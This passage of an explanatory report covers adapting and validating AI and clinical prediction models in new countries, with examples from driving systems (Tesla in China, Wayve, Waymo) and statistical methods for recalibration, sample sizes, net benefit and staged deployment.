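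Thatcham compared two ways of scoring, not two countries, so its results can't show whether the cars would do worse across a border. Euro NCAP (2025), which publishes vehicle safety ratings, also tests speed assistance in lorries. According to its protocol, the test is only an independent check on the manufacturer's own evidence and is not meant to give statistically significant evidence of performance across Europe. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, in the manual for one of its cars, warns that the system may malfunction if the text or picture on a sign differs from the standard it is designed for.

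### Tesla and Chinese bus and cycle lanes

Tesla's system steers the car as well as displaying a speed limit, so in China it also has to follow local lane rules. In January 2025, Elon Musk told investors that bus lanes were one of the company's biggest challenges there. Cars may use them only at certain hours, and a driver who enters at the wrong time gets an automatic fine. *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* (Hetzner, 2025) also reports that China did not let Tesla send training video abroad, and the US government did not let it train the system in China. Tesla's engineers therefore used videos of Chinese streets that they found on the internet.

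To use a bus lane legally, a car has to recognise the lane, read the hours on the sign and check the time. More Chinese training images can help with the first two steps. But traffic rules vary between Chinese cities, as zhangxinyue (2025) notes in *Tesla Rolls Out Full Self-Driving System in China*, so the car may also need a local rule base.

Tesla released a limited version of its Full Self-Driving software in China on 25 February 2025. Drivers still had to supervise it and were responsible for its mistakes. Chen Zhen, a car blogger, collected seven fines in one test drive in Beijing. The car had used bicycle lanes, crossed solid lines and driven straight on from lanes meant for turning, according to Automotive World's *Reports of Tesla FSD errors light up Chinese social media*.

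The Chinese car-review platform Dongchedi compared a Tesla with two Chinese cars that have similar features. Shine's *One night in Beijing* gives the results.

| Car | Driver interventions | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model Y | 24 | 34 |
| Li Auto L7 | 9 | 14 |
| AITO M9 | 12 | 14 |

The Chinese cars still committed 14 violations each, fewer than half as many as the Tesla. The difference fits the explanation that Tesla lacked local data and rules, but this was one test by one platform, and the cars also differ in their sensors and software.

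The system's trouble with bicycle lanes may partly come from American rules. Electrek reports that it did not account for the rule that Chinese drivers are not allowed to use bicycle lanes when turning. In California, drivers must move into the bicycle lane before turning right. A system trained on Californian drivers could therefore have learned a manoeuvre that drivers in China are penalised for, using traffic cameras. If so, the system recognised the lane correctly but applied the wrong country's rule, and training it on images of Chinese bicycle lanes alone would not have fixed the error.

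A year later, some owners praised the system for driving like a human, while others were still posting about fines for entering bicycle lanes, straddling lanes and running red lights, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Such posts can't show how often the errors occur, because nobody knows how many kilometres the cars drove without a fine.

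## Adapting a model to a new country

A hospital or carmaker that finds a foreign model inaccurate can adapt it instead of discarding it. Developers can change anything from one number to every parameter, and the more they change, the more local data they need. The methods for updating regression models are well established. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers of guidance and found growing agreement on how to update regression models, but no methods for updating deep neural networks.

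### From a new threshold to a new model

| Method | What the developer estimates from local data | What it can repair | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | One cut-off | Too many or too few alarms | The predicted risks and the ranking |
| Intercept update | One number, a | Risks that are too high or too low overall | Predictions that are too extreme, and the ranking |
| Logistic recalibration | Two numbers, a and b | Both of these calibration errors | The ranking and the relative weight of each predictor |
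| Re-estimated predictors | One or more coefficients | Predictors that matter more or less than at home | Causes of illness that the model omits |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of a network's parameters | Unfamiliar images and changed patterns | Whatever the local sample is too small to show |
| Full retraining | Everything | Any difference that the local data contain | Nothing, but it discards what the foreign data taught |

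A screening service that only wants to limit how many people it recalls can set a new threshold from the model's scores on local patients, without knowing who is ill. A service that wants to catch a chosen share of cases, as tuberculosis programmes do, also needs confirmed local cases. If a threshold catches 45 of 50 such cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 79% to 96%.

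An intercept update and logistic recalibration use the same formula:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p), where logit(p) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

Here p is the original prediction and p′ the corrected one. The developer finds a and b by fitting a regression to local outcomes with logit(p) as the only input. The coefficient b is called the calibration slope. Suppose a is −0.5, b is 0.8 and the model predicts a risk of 20%. The odds are 0.25, and their logarithm is −1.386. Multiplying by 0.8 gives −1.109, and adding −0.5 gives −1.609. The corrected odds are therefore 0.2, which is a risk of 16.7%.

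The same intercept and slope change a predicted risk of 60% to 46% and one of 2% to 2.6%. The smallest risks rise even though the intercept, a, is negative, because a slope below 1 pulls every prediction towards 50%.

An intercept update changes only a and keeps b at 1, so every patient's odds change by the same factor. With a at −0.5, the 20% risk becomes 13.2%. The earlier prevalence correction, which multiplied the odds by 0.184, was an intercept update with a at −1.69, calculated from disease rates instead of local outcomes. For equations that predict survival over time, the equivalent is to change the baseline, as SCORE2 and the kidney equation do to adjust to a region. The ratio of observed to predicted events is uncertain by about 20% in either direction with 100 local events, and by about 40% with 25.

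*A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains that logistic recalibration also leaves patients in the same order of predicted risk, so neither correction improves the ranking. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, which updates two models for stroke patients, notes that recalibration assumes the predictors' effects relative to one another are similar in the new country, even if the effects themselves are larger or smaller. If age counts twice as much as diabetes in the original model, it still does after recalibration. So no choice of a and b could have made one model fit head-injury patients in both rich and poorer countries.

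A developer can re-estimate only the coefficients that differ in the new country. *Predicting treatment resistance from first-episode psychosis using routinely collected clinical information* allowed logistic recalibration and a new coefficient for at most one predictor, to stay close to a test of the original model. If the developer re-estimates all the coefficients, only the choice of predictors is kept from the original model.

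The sepsis and Covid-19 teams adapted their models by fine-tuning, which does something similar for neural networks. Developers usually train in smaller steps than in the original training. They often freeze the early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges, and retrain only the last layer. Retraining only the last layer amounts to fitting a new regression with the network's own features as predictors. As the Hanoi result showed, a fine-tuned network doesn't always beat a new local model. It may also get worse on patients from the source country, which leaves the developer with two models to maintain.

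### Choosing a method when local events are few

Refitting a model to a small sample can make it worse. Suppose the original coefficient for diabetes is 0.7, which means that diabetes doubles the odds of death, and the true local value is 0.5. A hospital has records of 400 patients, of whom 100 had diabetes and 40 died. The standard error of a coefficient estimated from these records is about 0.35, so the new estimate will typically be further from the true value than the old one, which is off by 0.2. It could even come out below zero, which would make diabetes look protective. The hospital would need records of about 125 deaths before the new estimate was as good as the old one. In a model with a dozen predictors, each coefficient has this problem.

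Closed testing is a way to decide how much updating the data can support. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* applies it to four versions of a model, from the original to a complete refit. The table shows an invented example with six predictors. Misfit is minus twice the log-likelihood, so lower is better, and the last column gives the gap in misfit that chance would exceed only 5% of the time.

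| Version | Parameters estimated locally | Misfit | Gap to the refit | Gap needed to reject the version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 430 | 24 | 14.1 |
| Intercept update | 1 | 415 | 9 | 12.6 |
| Logistic recalibration | 2 | 412 | 6 | 11.1 |
| Complete refit | 7 | 406 | – | – |

The developer works down from the top and adopts the first version that the refit does not significantly beat. The original model fails because its gap of 24 exceeds 14.1. The intercept update passes. The refit has the lowest misfit, but its six extra parameters would lower the misfit by about six points on average even if they captured nothing real.

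The Dutch registry study *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* applied closed testing to a French and an American model that predict early death after a heart-valve procedure. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compared ways of updating a model repeatedly over time and found that closed testing changed the model least often.

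However, the procedure's result depends on sample size. With few events, hardly any difference is statistically significant, so the procedure tends to keep the original model even if that model is wrong. With a very large sample, it may select a refit because of differences too small to matter to a doctor.

Shrinkage sets a coefficient between its original value and the local estimate. If the original coefficient is 0.7 and the local estimate is 0.9, giving the local estimate a weight of one quarter produces 0.75. In the diabetes example, this weight would reduce the typical error to about 0.17, slightly better than the original model and half that of the refit. The best weight depends on how much the countries really differ, which nobody knows in advance. In Bayesian methods, the developer states beforehand how much the coefficients might plausibly differ, and the weight on the local data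 then grows with the number of events. Binuya and colleagues note that these methods suit samples of any size.

If records from several sites are available, developers can compare the updating methods directly. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a proposal by Snell and colleagues to apply each method at every site and combine the resulting calibration and discrimination. This comparison shows which method is most likely to work in the next population. The paper also repeats the rule that developers should measure the original model's local performance before changing it.

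### Adapting without local outcomes

Researchers have developed many ways to adapt a model using unlabelled data, but all of them rely on an assumption about which kind of shift has occurred.

Reweighting assumes covariate shift. Suppose 20% of the source patients and 40% of the target patients are over 70. The developer retrains the model on the source data, counting each older patient twice and each younger one as three-quarters of a patient. If only 1% of 1,000 source patients were over 70, each of those ten would have to count 40 times. The weighted data would then be only about as informative as 61 equally weighted patients, because a few cases would dominate the result. If the source data included nobody over 70, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

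Feature alignment trains a network so that its internal features look the same for both countries. A second network is trained to predict the country from the features, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail. This can remove differences caused by the scanner or camera, but it can also remove real differences between the countries. Suppose half of the source slides contain a tumour but only a tenth of the target slides do. If the alignment succeeds completely, any classifier built on the features flags the same share of slides in both countries. A classifier that is perfect on the source slides would then flag half of the target slides, and at least 40 of every 100 target slides would be false alarms. The developer would see only that the second network could no longer predict the country, which is the sign that alignment has worked.

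Test-time adaptation changes the model while it is in use. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages from the training images, and recomputing these averages from local images can undo a change in brightness or contrast. But if the local clinic has a much higher share of severe cases than the training data, recomputing the averages also removes part of what distinguishes those cases. Another method adjusts the network to make its answers more confident. This would make a model that is confidently wrong about tuberculosis scars even more confident in its errors, and in bad cases the adjusted network ends up giving every image the same answer.

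Benchmark results have been discouraging. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added unlabelled data to eight collections, including the Dutch tumour slides, and tested alignment and several other methods. On most collections, the methods did not reliably beat plain training on the labelled data. Developers also have to choose settings for each method, such as how strongly to align the features, and without local outcomes they can't tell which settings help.

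A small labelled sample is therefore useful even when it is too small for training. In the lidar study, ten labelled local scenes also recovered more accuracy than resizing the cars did. A hospital can't tell from a hundred X-rays with confirmed diagnoses whether a network's accuracy is 90% or 93%, but it can tell if the network labels every X-ray normal.

### Training on data from many countries

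Developers can try to avoid most of this work by training on data from several countries from the start. A network trained on images from many scanners is less likely to rely on the marks of one. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that developers of clinical models include several sites, standardise how each site defines and measures the predictors, and consider adding a trait such as the type of hospital as an input. They also recommend training on all sites but one and testing on the one left out, repeating this for each site to measure how much performance varies between places.

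A regression on pooled data from ten countries can estimate a baseline for each of them, but for an eleventh it can give only their average and a range. The hospital still needs local outcomes or national statistics to choose a value. In the intensive care studies, pooling foreign databases did not replace local training either. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain pooled training with specialised methods for unseen settings on seven image collections. No other method beat carefully tuned plain training by more than one percentage point on average.

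Hospitals that can't share records may still be able to share models. Binuya and colleagues describe "meta-models", which combine several published equations for the same outcome and are then updated on local data. They say the approach is fairly new and there is little guidance on it.

Medical foundation models are large networks that developers first train on broad medical data, often unlabelled, and then fine-tune for particular tasks. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, the study with the skin-disease images from Australia and New Zealand, tested this approach on several kinds of medical image. Depending on the task, networks first trained on unlabelled medical images needed between 1% and 33% of the new site's labelled data to match ordinary networks retrained on all of it. The approach can greatly reduce the need for labelled local data, but some are still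 necessary. A model that covers many diseases may also have been trained on data from only one country. Delphi-2M, for example, was trained only on data from British volunteers.

### Wayve and Waymo on foreign roads

Driving companies have made the boldest claims about multi-country training, but almost all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Wayve, a London company, trains one network to drive without detailed maps. In a March 2025 press release, *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US* (Automotive World), it claimed that 500 hours of American driving brought its system close to its British performance. The data was collected over eight weeks, which one car could do by driving nine hours a day. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the British-trained system did poorly in the US at first, improved fivefold after 100 hours of local data, and reached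 a 40-fold improvement after another 400. The company also claimed that training on British, American and German data together worked better in each country than training on local data alone, and that its first drives in Germany went three times as well as its first in the US.

Wayve's figures for Japan are hard to interpret. EVMagz repeats the company's claims that performance doubled within a month with 1% local data, and that after three months a single model with 2% Japanese data had improved by 275% in Japan. But the same model also improved by 210% in the US, 190% in Germany and 150% in Britain, so much of the Japanese gain may have come from general improvements. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) notes that the doubling was on the company's internal metric. Without a definition of that metric, the 275% gain does not show how often the car made mistakes.

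Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a tour of 90 cities with one model and no local fine-tuning. The company had never driven its system in 62% of the cities, but it had a little data from partners such as carmakers for most of these (47% of all the cities). Only 14%, or about 13 cities, were entirely new to the model. Supervisors were in the car for all of the more than 10,000 hours, and the article doesn't give a figure for how often they took over. The tour is evidence that one model can attempt ordinary driving in many countries, but not that it could do so unsupervised in any of them.

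Wayve's investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan now puts the total at more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan, and says the training data span over 70 countries. News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026) instead reports test drives in 70 countries, probably confusing where the data came from with where the cars drove. Data from a country are much weaker evidence that a model works there than a test in that country. Wayve (2026) announced supervised rides with Uber in London on 3 September, and plans a trial in Tokyo by the end of the year.

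Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, prepares for each new city separately. Waymo (2026) says it began in London with tests on a closed course, after which trained local drivers drove its cars by hand for tens of thousands of miles. It used this data to train the system in a simulated London, and in April 2026 it began autonomous driving with specialists at the wheel. The company also reports 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 170 million driverless miles, but all those miles were in the US. By mid-September it had no permit for commercial service in London, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026).

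Waymo has been testing since 2025 in Tokyo, where cars drive on the left and many streets are narrower than American ones, and hopes to launch there in 2027 (Herger, *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*, 2026). For its planned German service, it will again map the streets first and test with specialist drivers (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). So a company with 170 million driverless miles still takes one to two years to prepare for a new country, though some of that time goes to permits and local operations as well as the model.

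### One version or many

A model adapted separately for each country or hospital fits each place better, but every version needs its own tests and upkeep. Suppose 20 screening centres each find 30 cancers a year. If they all use the same model and threshold, they can pool 600 cancers a year to check whether it is missing more than it used to. If each has its own version, a centre has only its own 30 cancers to check, and finding a problem in one version may not help detect problems in the others. Updates multiply the work, since a hospital that revises its model every quarter will produce 24 versions in six years.

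Frequent updating can also introduce errors. Once doctors act on a model's warnings and prevent bad outcomes, recalibrating on the new outcomes will lower the predicted risk for the patients who were helped. Binuya and colleagues found no guidance on updating in this situation. They also describe how wasteful it has become to develop models separately. Breast cancer has about 60 prognostic models and cardiovascular disease more than 300, many with much the same predictors.

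Using a single version of the model for all countries concentrates the evidence on that version, but it may serve small countries worst. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. Suppose a change to the model raises accuracy by 0.1 points for 99% of the examples and lowers it by 5 points for the 1% from a small country. Average accuracy still rises by about 0.05 points, so training will favour the change. The developer can give that country's examples more weight, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate for everyone else. The developer will see the need for this only if the country's results are reported separately, because the loss is not visible in the average.

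Many developers keep one shared model and adapt a small part of it locally, such as a baseline, a threshold or a table of speed-sign meanings. This works when the countries differ mainly in that part. If the predictors relate to patients' outcomes differently in a small country, that country may have too few events to re-estimate those relationships. Its best option may be to shrink its estimates towards those of similar neighbours and share outcome data with them to improve the estimates.

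## What validation must show before deployment

A developer has to show that a model works in a new country, whether or not they have adapted it. This requires evidence for seven claims. The order of the claims matters, because a good test score means little until someone has described the patients or streets that the test should represent.

| Claim | Evidence for a model that predicts death in hospital | Evidence for a pedestrian detector |
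|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has described the target setting | Who the patients are, when staff will run the model and what they will do with the result | Roads, crossings, weather, hours and speeds |
| 2. The developer has listed the differences from the source country and their expected effects | Admission rules, treatments, tests and equipment, each with a predicted change in risk | Crossing types, clothing, behaviour and cameras, each with a predicted change in the miss rate |
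| 3. An independent local test sample exists | Local patients whose records played no part in training, adapting or setting the threshold | Encounters on local streets that are absent from the training data |
| 4. The model performs well enough at the local threshold | Discrimination, calibration and net benefit | Misses and false alarms at the one threshold the car will use |
| 5. The results hold for each subgroup and device | Results by age, sex, ethnic group, scanner and laboratory test | Results by height, skin colour, wheelchair use, lighting and camera |
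| 6. The system works in local practice | A silent trial, then a limited release | Running the software while a person drives, then supervised driving |
| 7. Someone will withdraw the model if it passes a stated limit | Limits on alarm rates and on deaths observed per death predicted | Limits on misses and on needless braking |

### Describing the setting and predicting the differences

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, advise researchers to choose test data that match the population and setting where staff will use the model. The timing must match too, so a model that surgeons will consult before an operation cannot use anything recorded during it. Convenient data often do not meet these conditions. UK Biobank recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its participants does not show how a model would perform for a patient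 of 75.

The developer should write down the expected effect of each difference before seeing any local results, because a developer who made no prediction can explain away almost any result. In the earlier ventilation example, the developer would predict that 45% of severely ill patients die in the target country, instead of 33%. If 46% die, the result supports the developer's account. If 60% die, something else differs, and the developer has to find it.

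Similarity between two countries is a weak reason to skip a local test. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients can still differ in routines and equipment.

### Leaving one country out

Data from several countries can help predict how a model will perform in a new one. In leave-one-country-out testing, developers train a model on all the countries but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each country. They then train the final model on all of them. Statisticians call the general method internal-external cross-validation. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, prefer it to setting aside one region for a single test, which wastes data and tempts researchers to try different splits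 until one gives a good result.

One example is a British model that predicts which Covid-19 inpatients will deteriorate. Its developers had data on 74,944 people from nine regions of the UK. They left out each region in turn and tested the model on it, and the c-statistic was always between 0.75 and 0.77. This is good evidence that the model will work in another British region but weak evidence that it will work in Vietnam, because all nine regions have much the same health system.

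The spread of results across countries matters more than their average, because each hospital uses the model in only one country. The table shows two invented models, each tested in five countries.

| Model | Deaths per 100 predicted, by country | Geometric mean | Likely range in a sixth country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 | 100 | 78 to 127 |
| B | 50, 70, 100, 140, 200 | 100 | 19 to 527 |

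The geometric mean suits ratios because it treats half as many deaths as predicted and twice as many as equally large errors. The last column gives a 95% prediction interval, which treats the five countries as a random sample of the places where the model might be used and ignores chance variation within each country. Even model A's interval is fairly wide, because five countries is a small sample. Testing in more countries would make the average more precise, but the interval can't become narrower than the real differences between countries.

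Some real models resemble model B, such as the Covid-19 model that Van Calster and colleagues describe, whose interval was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted. The interval for its calibration slope was 0.34 to 0.66. A hospital that adopted the model could therefore be almost sure that its predictions would be too extreme, but could not know whether they would be too high or too low on average.

Leave-one-country-out testing evaluates a method of building models rather than the specific model to be deployed, because each round trains a slightly different one. It also overestimates performance if the model was already trained on data from the omitted country, as CLIP may have been on Polish street images in its original training. The new country may also be unlike any of those tested.

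Many products have been tested in too few countries to estimate how much their performance varies between countries. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers software for eye images, found external validation in only one country each for MONA DR, AEYE-DS and EyeCheckup, and none for OphtAI.

### An independent local sample

A local test sample should exclude everyone whose records the developer used to train the model, fine-tune it or choose its threshold. Otherwise the score will be too high. Collins and colleagues measured this effect in 20,207 injured patients, of whom 3,089 died. A model built on all of them had a c-statistic of 0.815. When they built models on small random subsets and scored each one on the patients used to build it, the c-statistics ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

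A hospital with few deaths may not have enough patients for separate adaptation and test samples, so Collins and colleagues recommend bootstrapping. The hospital adapts the model on all its patients and scores it on the same patients. It then repeats the whole adaptation on about 500 random resamples of them, each time comparing the new version's score on the resample with its score on the original patients. The average drop estimates how much the first score overstates the model's performance, and the hospital subtracts it from that score. This is practical for a recalibration that changes one or two numbers, but it may take too much computing for a large neural network.

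### How many patients

A validation study of 100 patients can make a perfectly calibrated model look poorly calibrated. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of that size for a perfectly calibrated Covid-19 model. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies.

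They give a formula for the number of patients, n, needed to check whether a model predicts the right number of events overall:

n = (1 − φ) ÷ (φ × SE²)

Here φ is the share of patients who have the outcome, and SE is the target standard error of the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected events. With an SE of 0.051, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% below the ratio to about 10% above it. With an SE of 0.114, it runs from 20% below to 25% above.

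| Outcome rate | Patients needed at SE = 0.051 | Patients needed at SE = 0.114 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,460 (346 events) | 690 (69 events) |
| 2% | 18,840 (377 events) | 3,770 (75 events) |

The required number of events hardly depends on the outcome rate, but a rare outcome takes many more patients to produce them.

Riley and colleagues let researchers choose the standard error for this ratio, because the right value depends on the setting. They suggest 0.051 for the calibration slope. For a rare outcome, the same value may be stricter than necessary, because a 10% error in a 2% risk is 0.2 percentage points, which would rarely change a treatment. A 10% error in a 40% risk is four percentage points.

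Researchers should calculate the sample size needed to estimate the ratio of observed to expected events, the calibration slope, the c-statistic and, where the model guides decisions, net benefit, then use the largest of the four. For a Covid-19 model with an outcome rate of 43%, estimating the ratio required 423 patients, the c-statistic 347 and the slope 949. The old rule of thumb of 100 events would have required only 233 patients, and calibration curves from samples of that size differed by 20 to 25 percentage points at most levels of risk. The sample must be larger when patients in the target population resemble one another, because their predicted risks cover a narrower range.

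### Net benefit

A model can rank patients well and still lead doctors to treat the wrong people. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) points out that the c-statistic and calibration take no account of the decision that the model is meant to inform. Net benefit does. It counts the patients whom doctors rightly treat and subtracts a penalty for those they treat needlessly:

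net benefit = [true positives − false positives × t ÷ (1 − t)] ÷ n

The threshold t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. A doctor who sets t at 20% accepts four needless treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts as a quarter of a true positive. The table uses this weighting for the earlier example of a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Per 1,000 patients | Source country (10% ill) | Target country (2% ill) |
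|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Net benefit of treating flagged patients | 57.5 | −8.5 |
| Net benefit of treating everybody | −125 | −225 |
| Net benefit of treating nobody | 0 | 0 |

In the target country, using the model is worse than treating nobody, because only 14% of flagged patients are ill. If a safer treatment were worth giving at a risk of 10%, each false positive would count a ninth as much as a true positive, and the model's net benefit there would be about 5 per 1,000. The right threshold may also differ between countries, for example because complications are more common in one of them. In part 2 of their series, Riley and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on a threshold or a range of thresholds with doctors and patients before the analysis.

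A badly calibrated model can still be useful. In one example, a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack had a calibration slope of 0.72 in a test on 38,642 patients. It overestimated risks above 20% but was accurate below 15%, the range in which doctors are likely to make their decisions. Its net benefit was positive at every threshold below 44%. Checking calibration only in ten equal-sized groups of patients would have missed most of the overestimate, because nine of the groups had predictions below 20%.

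A model can also do well on one measure of calibration and poorly on another. Riley and colleagues tested a Dutch model of breast cancer recurrence on 686 German patients. Its calibration slope was 1.10, close to the ideal of 1, but 27% more patients had a recurrence than it predicted.

### How many pedestrians

A pedestrian detector needs a different calculation because the developer has to show that misses are rare enough. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that a car detects all of n pedestrians in time is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If the car detects all n, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters with no misses, or about 4,740 with one.

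A model's success at zebra crossings is weak evidence that it will succeed at pelican crossings, so the developer needs about 3,000 encounters at each type. Britain also has puffin and toucan crossings, which brings the total to about 12,000. Separate results for day and night would double that to about 24,000.

Counting video frames overstates how many encounters a model has been tested on. If a camera records 30 frames a second and the car approaches each pedestrian for five seconds, 3,000 frames contain only 20 pedestrians. Detecting all 20 shows only that the miss rate is below about 14%. The British audit of JAAD found 25 videos with designated crossings. If each contains one encounter, the miss rate could still be as high as 11% even if the model detected every pedestrian.

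Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives the example of a car that must detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next nine too, so the chance of missing it in ten consecutive frames is probably much higher than the roughly one in ten trillion expected if misses were independent. Encounters are also not fully independent if they all come from one crossing on one afternoon, so developers should spread them over many places and days.

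### Subgroups and devices

Each subgroup or device needs its own sample. At the stricter target and a 10% outcome rate, three makes of scanner need 10,380 patients instead of the 3,460 needed for one. Finding no significant difference between devices does not prove that they perform equally. With only 25 events among patients scanned on one make, the ratio of observed to expected events could be off by 40% by chance. A developer that can't collect enough data can narrow its claim to the scanners it has tested, just as a carmaker limits a driving system to certain roads.

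### Silent trials and staged release

Testing a model on old records doesn't show whether it will receive its data on time in a working hospital. *STEP* (2026) describes a silent trial as one in which the model runs unchanged on live data in the setting where staff will eventually use it, but clinicians don't see its predictions. A review that *STEP* cites found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

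*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions of children to the heart services, and the researchers compared its predictions with the actual stays. A trial of this size is a rough check. For an outcome that affects 10% of patients, it would include about 105 events, which leaves the ratio of observed to expected events uncertain by about 20%.

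*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using a silent trial to measure discrimination, calibration and net benefit, and to estimate how many alerts staff will receive. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software in which the team used the silent phase to configure the system and prepare its safety case. But the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials vary widely and have no formal guidance, so a purchaser has to ask what a particular trial measured.

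A silent trial can't show how people will react to the model, so it would not have revealed that Thai nurses discouraged patients from taking part in eye screening. A hospital can follow the silent trial with a limited release in a few wards, where doctors review each alert before acting. If doctors usually agree with the model, they may be relying on it sensibly or trusting it too much. To find out whether patients benefit, the hospital needs a comparison group, preferably a randomised one. *AI as an intervention* notes that randomised trials are expensive, which is a reason to run the cheaper silent trial first. Carmakers can use similar stages, running the software while a person drives and then letting it drive under supervision, as Waymo has done in London.

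### Limits that end a model's use

In *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024), Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, some of whom work for a medical software company, propose three kinds of trigger for revalidating a model: a fixed schedule, an event such as a safety incident or new equipment, and a shift that continuous monitoring detects in the model's inputs or outputs.

A trigger for withdrawal also needs a numerical limit and a person with the authority to act on it. In Scotland, a rule to suspend the breast-screening software on any machine with a monthly recall rate above 15% would have detected the jump in recalls within a month of each upgrade. Alarm rates work well for this because a hospital has them immediately. Deaths within 30 days take longer to count, and a ten-year heart attack prediction can't be checked in time to protect the first patients.

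Hellmeier and colleagues describe a commercial sepsis model that produced many more alerts per patient in 24 hospitals after Covid-19 arrived. At least one large hospital turned it off. A hospital can turn a model off alone but needs the manufacturer's help to adapt it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

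### Whether a model is ever validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. The answers used to test a model can also depend on who supplied them. In one study they cite, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. Good results from dozens of places would be reassuring but would not guarantee good results in the next one. The group also objects to journals requiring an external validation with every new model, since researchers may report only a setting where the model did well.

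Youssef and colleagues want to replace external validation with recurring local validation, in which each site tests a model before using it and at intervals afterwards. Their main example is a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced that it would adapt the next version to each site.

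They add that external validation "may not even be necessary", which goes too far for a model from abroad. Results from other countries show how much the model's performance varies, and if it has failed in most of them, a hospital can reject it without using any local data. Hellmeier and colleagues keep at least one external test as a baseline and add local testing at each site.

The main objection to recurring local validation is its cost. If 20 hospitals each tested a model to the stricter standard for a 10% outcome, they would need 69,200 patients in total, and more each time they repeated the test. Riley and colleagues note that collecting new data is slow and expensive, while existing records are cheaper but may lack some of the model's predictors. Youssef and colleagues note that small local samples can help adapt a model, but a sample large enough to improve a model may still be too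 small to show that the adapted model performs well enough.

Small countries have the most difficulty collecting enough data. Suppose a country treats 1,000 patients a year for a condition that kills 2% of them. Collecting data on 18,840 patients would take almost 19 years, by which time the treatment would probably have changed. But after 15 months the country would have about 25 deaths, enough to estimate the ratio of observed to expected deaths to within a factor of about 1.5 and to detect an error as large as the one the Framingham equations made for high-risk men in China.

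How much those 25 deaths add depends on how much the model's results vary across other countries. They add little for a consistent model like A, because the foreign results already put the ratio between 78 and 127 per 100 predicted. For a model like B, they provide most of the information, and would narrow the likely range from 19–527 to about 70–145 if the local ratio were also close to 100. A small country can therefore reasonably accept a smaller local test for a model that has performed consistently elsewhere, but it has no good reason to skip the test.

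*Bayesian sample size calculations* argues that using a model is the better choice if its expected net benefit is higher than that of the alternatives, even if the estimate is uncertain. This is sound when a hospital has to decide immediately, but a hospital that can first run a silent trial for a year can reduce the uncertainty without exposing patients to the model's mistakes.

### What the standards add

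*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Researchers should state how the test data differ from the development data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors, and justify the sample size. They should also give confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, and report any variation they examined between hospitals or countries. Because the checklist covers reporting rather than quality, a developer could follow it and still report that nobody has tested the model in the target country.

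*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 16 questions for judging how a study's researchers developed a model and 18 for judging how they tested it. It separates the risk of bias from applicability, which is whether the study matches the assessor's own patients and setting. A careful American test of an American model could have a low risk of bias but still raise serious concerns about applicability for an assessor in Leeds. One question is whether the sample size was reasonable, but the assessor has to decide what counts as reasonable.

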